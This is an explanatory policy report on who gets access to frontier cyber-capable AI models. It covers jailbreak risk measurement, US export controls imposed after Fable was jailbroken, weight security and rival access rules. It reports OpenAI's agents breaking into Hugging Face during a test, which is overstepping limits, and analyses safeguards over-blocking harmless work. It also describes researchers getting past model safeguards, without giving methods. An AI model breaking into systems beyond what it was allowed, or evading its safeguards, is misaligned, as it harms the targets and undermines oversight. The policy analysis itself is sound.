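Attackers can try again after a failed attempt. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 23% after three attempts, 59% after ten and 93% after 30. In this example, closing an account after three suspicious requests would help a lot, provided the attacker couldn't open another.

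Real attempts aren't independent. Perhaps 8.5% of the test requests work every time and the rest never do. An attacker who found one of the working requests would then almost always succeed, while one who knew only the others never would, even though the refusal rate is the same in both cases.

A fixed test also contains only jailbreaks its designers already had, and OpenAI trains and checks its models against known jailbreaks. Attackers can invent new ones and change them when they fail. But the figure seems to measure only Astra's own refusals. An attacker who got past them would still face classifiers and account reviews, and might need the model's help with several more steps. An attacker's real chance of failure could therefore be higher or lower than 91.5%.

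Anthropic's tests have a similar limit, because nobody in them was trying to evade the safeguards. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks when the classifiers were set to block requests outright, which is good evidence that the classifiers recognise openly dangerous requests. Outside testers have got past some of Fable's safeguards, though when Anthropic relaunched the model, it knew of no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help.

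### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak that reveals information already available from every public model is much less dangerous than one that reveals a new zero-day. Anthropic has drafted a scale with its Glasswing partners to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could discover the jailbreak. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below.

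The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak used to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This standard is relative, so it measures the added risk well, but the result depends on which other tools the scorer considers. Anthropic has an interest in rating jailbreaks of its own models as minor. The draft partly guards against this by letting a reviewer raise the calculated level but not lower it. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

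### What the blocks cost honest users

Both companies say that their safeguards sometimes block safe work. Anthropic acknowledges complaints from many users that Fable's safeguards are too broad. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the model's checks would create more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and could stop long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security.

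It is harder to work out how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Anthropic says they disrupt less than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes requests it meant to block. The figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, as well as cybersecurity.

Most of the sessions that classifiers block could be harmless. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and the classifiers block 99% of malicious sessions and 2% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, they would block 990 malicious sessions and 19,980 harmless ones. About 95% of the blocked sessions would be harmless, although only about 2% of all sessions would be blocked.

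Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as strong. If so, and if the two models received similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were probably unnecessary.

Anthropic's earlier cyber safeguards appear to have lowered Fable's performance on other technical work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and mathematical proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where its earlier, less precise safeguards had intervened. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because the gap is only about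 1.8 times its standard error if the two results are independent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a different benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, which suggests that the newer safeguards interfere less with this kind of work.

The average also doesn't show which users are blocked most. CovertSwarm, a company that tests clients' security, writes in *Claude Fable 5* that "for anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." If 2% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers blocked all of them, the overall rate would be only 2%, but Fable would be useless for that work. Anthropic classed malware analysis as benign in July but warned in October that its classifiers might interrupt it. Verification reduces the blocks for some of these users.

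thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the trade-off by arguing that the alternative to Fable was never Mythos for everyone. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would have kept the model restricted and the public would have had Opus 4.8 all the time. This is a good answer for a programmer whom the classifiers interrupt once a week. It is less comforting to a defender who has no verified access and mainly needs the help that Fable blocks. That defender gets Opus 4.8 either way, while an attacker may have moved on to a strong open-weight model.

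### Protecting the weights

All of these layers depend on people using the model through the developer's systems. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without classifiers or account reviews and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer couldn't cut off their access. The Discord group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April could be cut off because it was using a copy hosted by someone else.

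Selling Fable to the public makes the weights harder to protect, because Fable runs on the same weights as Mythos. Fable 5.2 is available from Anthropic and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the companies involved have to protect the weights wherever they run or store them. Anthropic would probably have needed fewer copies if it had kept the model for a few partners.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes several protections for Astra and similar models. The company uses stricter isolation, which limits the connections between the machines that hold a model and other systems. It also encrypts checkpoints, so a stolen file is useless without its key, and monitors what its models do internally. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to add controls like these. The controls were partly meant to contain the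 models, but isolation also makes it harder for a human thief to get data out.

These measures are sensible, but the overview gives little information about how well they work. A developer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption mainly protects stored copies. OpenAI doesn't say in the overview how many employees can access the weights or whether outsiders have tried to steal them in a test. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 explains the classifiers at length but doesn't cover weight security, though the company may describe it elsewhere.

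Developers can also slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 20 megabits per second, copying them would take about nine days even if the thief used the entire allowance, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, so physical security matters too.

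Distillation can copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights, so Fable's classifiers also reroute requests that look like part of a distillation attempt.

Stolen weights lose much of their value once anyone can download a similar model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, came out in November. Someone who had stolen Mythos 5 in June would therefore have had about five months' advantage over people who waited for the free model. This makes the newest weights the most important to protect. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic put its newest weights into a public product on the day it announced them.

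## What part have governments taken in deciding access?

Until June 2026, developers decided who could use their strongest models. That month the US government set up a voluntary system for testing such models before release, used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers. No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but after June companies had good reason to seek the government's agreement.

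Officials had already been testing models with the companies' consent. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials can learn what a model can do from these tests, but the tests don't give them the power to stop its release.

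### The order of June 2

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal agencies. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days to set up this process:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials first.
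3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers don't have to take part. The order also states that nothing in this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a law to base it on.

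In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though some summaries describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Thirty days may be enough to test a model but not to protect most organisations from the flaws it finds, since the median organisation in Verizon's figures takes 43 days just to install a fix. Most of the head start for defenders would therefore have to come from the partner stage.

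Keeping the benchmarks secret prevents developers from training models on the answers and attackers from learning from the targets. But Austin and Barsky (2026) warn in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* that secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to predict whether its model will qualify. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

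The NSA also has its own use for a model that finds zero-days, because part of its work is breaking into foreign networks. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but leaves the details to the agencies.

### A framework that few people have seen

The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through it with selected companies. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and uninvited companies didn't know what it contained. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that those companies might not volunteer for reviews they know so little about. The framework was still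 unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covers.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticises the government for hiding the criteria and the reasoning behind each decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the technical tests classified but publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and the steps the NSA's director follows. A developer could then predict whether officials would want to review its model, but would not learn how to pass the tests.

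It is also unclear how many companies take part. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A separate directive in June told intelligence and defence agencies to form close partnerships with the industry (Defense One, 2026).

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm the findings and decide what to patch first. This addresses the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Project Glasswing ran into. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, was due on July 2, and the administration announced it on July 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administration launched Gold Eagle Initiative, implementing AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules*. CyberScoop reported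 at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving information about vulnerabilities. It seems to be focusing on banks first, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that it is separate from the process for reviewing models.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, a week after the order. Anyone could use Fable, but only a small number of Glasswing partners got access to Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that on Thursday, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say the models could be jailbroken.

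On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had already started checking some users' passports, but it couldn't check every Fable user's nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for all customers, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

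The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order, though the order was voluntary. Anthropic called the letter a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

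Officials also gave different accounts of what prompted the letter. In June, one told Axios that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true if the call led to the evaluation, but officials would then have had only about a day to do it.

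Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict before the export controls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Some people therefore saw the export controls as another punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought them on itself by publicly warning how dangerous its models were. The administration may also have sincerely feared for security, and the public evidence doesn't show which motive mattered most.

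The government restored access in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed off until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30 and Anthropic made it available again the next day.

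By then, Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests. These promises go further than the June 2 order in some ways. Anthropic made them after the government had shown it could take a product off the market.

### Did the jailbreak expose anything new?

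The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. This added risk only if people could not already do the same with other models.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the demonstration gave attackers no help that they couldn't have got from a model they could download.

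Officials disagreed and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). But the government has not published a comparison with other models, so it has not publicly shown that these capabilities exceeded those of other models.

Anthropic's evidence is better but still incomplete. The company ran the comparison itself, had a strong interest in the result, and tested only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. A method that works on easy flaws might also work on harder ones, where Fable is more skilled than public models. Anthropic says the method only gave access to work that its classifiers block as a precaution. It also says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extremely strong. If CAISI agrees with that description, the government's own testers thought more highly of the original safeguards than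 the officials who imposed the controls did.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts ordinary users' harmless programming work more often.

The controls were also poorly matched to the problem. If the danger was that criminals could jailbreak Fable, a rule based on nationality would have left American criminals with access and taken it from foreign defenders. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to approved partners, who were using it to find and fix flaws.

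One official gave Axios a different reason, that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own systems before the models returned (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). This better explains why the shutdown was complete, but 18 days is short, at least if government agencies install fixes no faster than the median organisation.

### Is using a model an export?

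Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But chips physically leave the country, while someone in France uses Fable by sending a question to Anthropic's computers and getting an answer back.

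Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this applies to Fable, because its users never see the model's weights or source code. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It also mentions a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the department doesn't already have that power.

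Commerce could argue that a model's answers can reveal its technology, since a rival could distil a new model from enough of them. *Harvard Law Review* replies that the rules don't treat ordinary software this way. Giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, but it shows that Commerce would need a new interpretation of its rules.

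Another weakness is that the letter covered foreigners from every country, while one of the two provisions it cites concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. The other provision fits better because it allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, but it still applies only if using a model is an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from much of the court review that other agencies face, which makes them harder to challenge even when the legal argument is good.

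On June 18, a group of House members asked whether Commerce had shown Anthropic the evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would have to happen before access could return, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later said that Commerce's letters imposing such controls don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review applications for export licences. Commerce could therefore impose the controls with fewer checks than it would use to grant an exception to them.

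### GPT-5.6 and the list of customers

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners, reportedly about 20 organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to release the model to everyone as fast as it could. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

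Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the geopolitical research firm Stratfor, describes the partners as government-vetted. The difference may have been small in practice, since OpenAI was unlikely to keep a partner that officials opposed.

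OpenAI accepted the delay but said that government reviews like this one were not sustainable. It described the limited launch as a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process for later models.

OpenAI says it first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, though some reports say the first was GPT-5.6 Sol. So the High rating alone doesn't explain why the government asked for a limited launch in June. The timing suggests that the new order and the dispute over Fable mattered more.

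The limited launch lasted 13 days, which was too short for most organisations to patch the vulnerabilities GPT-5.6 found. It gave officials and the first partners time to test the model and its safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said whether those tests led to any changes before the general release.

### Is the voluntary system really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the political right, made much the same argument on the day GPT-5.6 launched. Both cite how the government treated Fable and GPT-5.6 within weeks of an order that had rejected licensing.

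When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. A company can still refuse, but it now risks losing its foreign customers the same evening, and perhaps its American ones too.

The public record contains one forced shutdown and one requested delay, both in June, so the argument is slightly overstated if it is taken to mean that the government now approves every strong model. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials approved those releases, only tested the models or did neither. Officials still have some influence over who gets the most dangerous abilities, because Anthropic now reviews applicants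 for its highest access tier together with the government.

### What Britain and the EU can do

Britain has mainly tested models. AISI was one of the groups that tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and it has published many of the most useful comparisons between restricted and public models. Outsiders can check its published results more easily than the NSA's classified benchmarks. But AISI depends on developers for access, and it can't stop them from releasing a model.

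The EU has more legal power. Its AI Act requires developers to assess risks. It also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Commission can therefore keep a dangerous model off the European market against its developer's wishes.

Neither government can make an American company supply a model that the US government has told it to withhold. The June letter applied equally to British and European defenders and to anyone in China, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to bring back its international Glasswing partners. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations.

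It is also unclear whether allied governments can be trusted partners under the American framework. When Axios asked in August, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. The question matters to Americans too, because their companies use software and equipment from allied countries, and flaws that the makers can't find remain in American networks.

### Four ways to control access

The government has used three instruments so far. Licensing, the fourth in the table, would require a developer to get official permission before release.

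| Instrument | Speed | Legal basis | Who can review a decision | Effect on allies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing | Up to 30 days before release to partners | The developer's consent | Few people, because the benchmarks and framework are secret | Depends on whether they count as trusted partners |
| Customer approval | 13 days for GPT-5.6 | A government request | No clear route, because there is no formal order to challenge | They wait unless they are on the list |
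| Export control | Hours to impose, 18 days to lift | Export law, in a disputed interpretation | Courts, within narrow limits | Can cut all of them off at once |
| Licensing | Slow to create, then as fast as the law requires | A new law from Congress | Courts, if the law allows appeals | Depends on the law, which could exempt them |

Export control is the only one of the four that the government can impose within hours on a company that refuses to cooperate. That could be valuable if someone discovered a jailbreak that really did make Mythos-level attacks available to everyone. But the government can act this fast partly because it skips steps that would catch a mistake. In June, Commerce acted without formal approval from other departments, and its letter to Anthropic didn't give the details of its concern.

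Customer approval caused much less disruption, because OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6 and nobody relied on it. It also gave courts the least to examine. If officials quietly drop a company from a list, the company may never find out, and the developer has little reason to complain on its behalf. The Center for American Progress worries that a government could use such lists to favour its allies or a competitor it has invested in. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect.

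Voluntary testing interferes least with companies, and it can reveal a problem before anyone outside the developer has the model. But it works only for developers that take part, and a foreign company that publishes its weights can ignore it, as can a small American company that has never seen the framework. The other instruments don't work much better on open-weight models from abroad. For example, the Commerce Department can't require an export licence for a model that a Chinese company has already published.

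Licensing would take longest to set up but could have public criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the June order already created a government test for when a model becomes dangerous, which a licensing system would need. Congress could also require tests without giving officials the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal of this kind, under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model but the developer could launch it if CAISI missed a deadline. How well such a rule worked would depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. If CAISI could test four models a month and developers submitted six, two would reach the public untested.

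## Who should be let in, and who should decide?

A government can test a model and allow its release without settling which defenders should get it first. A developer could start with the makers of the most widely used software, admit every defender who passes a check, or open the model to everyone. It could also leave the choice to an independent or public body. All four options have serious supporters, and they would treat these three applicants very differently:

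- A volunteer looks after a free library, a piece of reusable code that thousands of other programs include.
- A hospital is in a country where the developer doesn't offer its services. Some of its software comes from a small local company.
- A security firm competes with a company that already has the model.

### When is another user worth the risk?

Suppose each honest user prevents *b* attacks on average by finding and fixing flaws, and each malicious user carries out *c* attacks that they couldn't have managed otherwise. If a share *m* of the new users is malicious, admitting them reduces the total number of attacks when

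(1 − *m*)*b* > *mc*, or *m* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

With invented values of 0.02 for *b* and 10 for *c*, admitting a group helps only if fewer than about one in 500 of its members are malicious. The maker of an operating system might prevent five attacks instead of 0.02, because its patches protect all its users, so admitting such makers would help even if almost a third of them were malicious. If attackers could already download a similar model, *c* might fall to 0.1, and admitting the original group would help as long as fewer than one in six of its members were malicious.

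People who favour the first three options disagree mostly about these numbers. The case for a public body also depends on who suffers the attacks and whether they had any say in the decision.

### Makers of critical software first

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with companies whose systems make up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". When Microsoft repairs Windows, hospitals and security firms get the patch without using the model. Restricting access to these companies also gives Anthropic fewer users to monitor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls this approach differential access, and its *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that it can "buy defenders time to prepare". It adds that many operators of critical infrastructure lack the money or expertise to use AI for defence, so giving them the model first might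 achieve little.

The volunteer gets access under this rule only if someone recognises how important the library is. Anthropic did invite open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme.

The hospital doesn't get the model, but Anthropic has been working with partners to build Mythos 5 into security products that hospitals already use. This could help if a partner is allowed to sell the product in the hospital's country. But it's possible that nobody is checking the local company's software. Mosk notes that Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia from joining.

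A security firm left out of the launch has to compete with firms that have better tools. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that CrowdStrike was a launch partner while smaller security companies were not. Singh also worries that Google could secure its browser before its rivals could secure theirs. The harm to rival browsers seems to have been limited, because Mythos Preview was helping Mozilla repair Firefox within two weeks of the announcement.

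A drawback of this rule is that flaws in less prominent software will stay hidden from defenders for longer. The rule is easiest to defend as a temporary measure. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which is very critical of access restrictions, concedes that a restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

### Every defender who passes a check

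A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI argued for a broader approach. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wants to rely on "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time.

The best argument for this approach is that no developer knows in advance which defenders matter most. Attackers look for weak software, which may be an obscure library rather than a famous operating system. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly argues that a closed circle leaves defence "dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions", and favours verified access as a compromise between a closed model and a public one.

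The volunteer can get access with a passport, and the security firm can with the same evidence as its competitor. But the hospital can't get access with an identity check or any other evidence, because the developer doesn't serve its country.

Objective rules aren't necessarily neutral. OpenAI still chooses which countries and kinds of evidence count. A requirement for professional certificates applies equally to every applicant, but a large firm can pay for its staff's exams more easily than a volunteer can pay for their own. OpenAI also began with a fairly small group when the risk was higher. In the same post, it announced that its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, would go first to vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

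Some verified users will misuse the model under this rule. The rule still makes sense if they are rare and the developer can catch them quickly.

### Open to everyone

Some supporters of open access want developers to sell their strongest models widely, while others want developers to release the weights openly. The difference is important because a developer can close a customer's account but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this argument against releasing the weights of highly capable models.

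The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is in the first camp. Its *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* gives the example of a bank and an attacker that have the same model. It argues that the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code continuously, and once it fixes a flaw, nobody can exploit that flaw again. Joshua Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that better defensive methods will come from "as wide and as diverse a constituency of defenders as possible". Graduate students and professors did much of the early work on fuzzing, and a locked-down model would exclude many of their successors.

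In the second camp, Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that open models give defenders the same kind of tools attackers can get. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* makes a similar case on behalf of a large group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and CrowdStrike. These four were also Glasswing partners, so companies can support open models and still accept early access to a closed one. NVIDIA concedes that people can misuse open models for cyberattacks, but says closed models carry this risk too.

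#### Will attackers get the models anyway?

Tim Hudson, president of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, thinks organisations should assume attackers will get any tool. He says in *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026) that if your security depends on keeping a tool from an adversary, "you do not have a security model". He thinks defenders should instead limit what each account can do and keep logs they can check afterwards. The foreign-policy think tank CEPA argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind.

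They are probably right about the long run, since an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 about five months after its release. But this doesn't settle whether to restrict a model at release. Releasing it immediately gives five extra months of access to both attackers and the defenders whom a restriction would exclude. R Street's bank is better off with immediate release only if it can fix its flaws before the attacker uses them.

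#### The Hugging Face investigation

Supporters of open models often cite Hugging Face's July 2026 investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. The credentials in those records never left the company's systems.

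ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* concludes that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence, because using the best closed models requires advance approval. Hugging Face makes a narrower recommendation, to have a capable model ready to run before an attack, and says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Its narrower lesson fits the evidence better. GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so Hugging Face needed a good model it could control, not the strongest one. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, blames the lack of a verified way for attack investigators to get past the safeguards. She slightly overstates the problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes for verified defenders. But a company that applied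 on the day of an attack would probably have got its answer too late.

#### Who gains from open weights?

If the model's weights are open, all three applicants can get it. The hospital may gain the most, because no foreign company or government can cut off its access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders need "independent control" of these abilities as well as access to them. The hospital would still need suitable computers and someone who knows what to do with the results.

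Releasing a model's weights also gives every attacker permanent access to it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites research in which people removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* counters that few people could afford to run a model as strong as Mythos. That argument looks weaker now that AISI has measured a cost of about $42 per successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Interconnects also acknowledges that cyber abuse might make it "morally grey" to release weights above some level of ability.

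### A public or independent body

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, objects to developers making the choice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, quotes his complaint that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and an international agreement that includes China.

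This argument holds even if Anthropic chose well. The hospital's patients bear some of the risk from Anthropic's decision, but they can't challenge it or replace the people who made it.

Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide how much access people should have to a model. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody independent checks their work. Lawmakers can set thresholds with more authority, but these are imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that publishes its criteria and checks the developer's evidence. It would rate a model on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of these ratings would determine how tightly to restrict the model. This is a reasonable way to sort models, but it is less helpful for deciding which of two hospitals should get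 access to one.

A public body could admit the volunteer after counting how many programs depend on the library. It could treat the security firm fairly if nobody from a competitor took part in the decision. The hospital's chances would depend on who ran the body. An American agency would have little reason to give a foreign hospital priority, and an international one couldn't make an American company break US export rules.

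The main risk is delay. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview on some tests in about three weeks, so a body that took two months to agree on a list would have used up much of the head start. R Street adds that officials can choose badly and that large firms are better at lobbying them.

| Rule | Volunteer | Hospital | Security firm | Risk it accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical software makers first | Only if someone recognises the library's importance | No, but it gets partners' patches | No | Hidden flaws in less prominent software |
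| Every verified defender | Yes, in a supported country | No | Yes, with enough evidence | Misuse by some approved users |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes, if it has the staff and computers | Yes | Permanent access for attackers |
| Public or independent body | Probably | Only if the body and the law allow it | Probably | Delay and political influence |

### What a third-party body would need

Anthropic raised a similar idea when it announced Glasswing. It wrote that "an independent, third-party body" with members from companies and governments might be the ideal home for large security projects in the medium term. It didn't say whether this body would take over from Anthropic in deciding who gets a model.

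The closest thing so far is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Its members share a team that fixes and discloses flaws in open-source software. This addresses the repair bottleneck, but Akrites' announced job doesn't include deciding who may use a model. Some developers also distrust it. In a mailing-list exchange quoted in Perez (2026), Eli Schwartz blames Akrites' corporate backers for putting open-source users at risk, and says that members can pay their dues in AI computing credits. A body that depends on AI companies for its budget would find it hard to rule against them.

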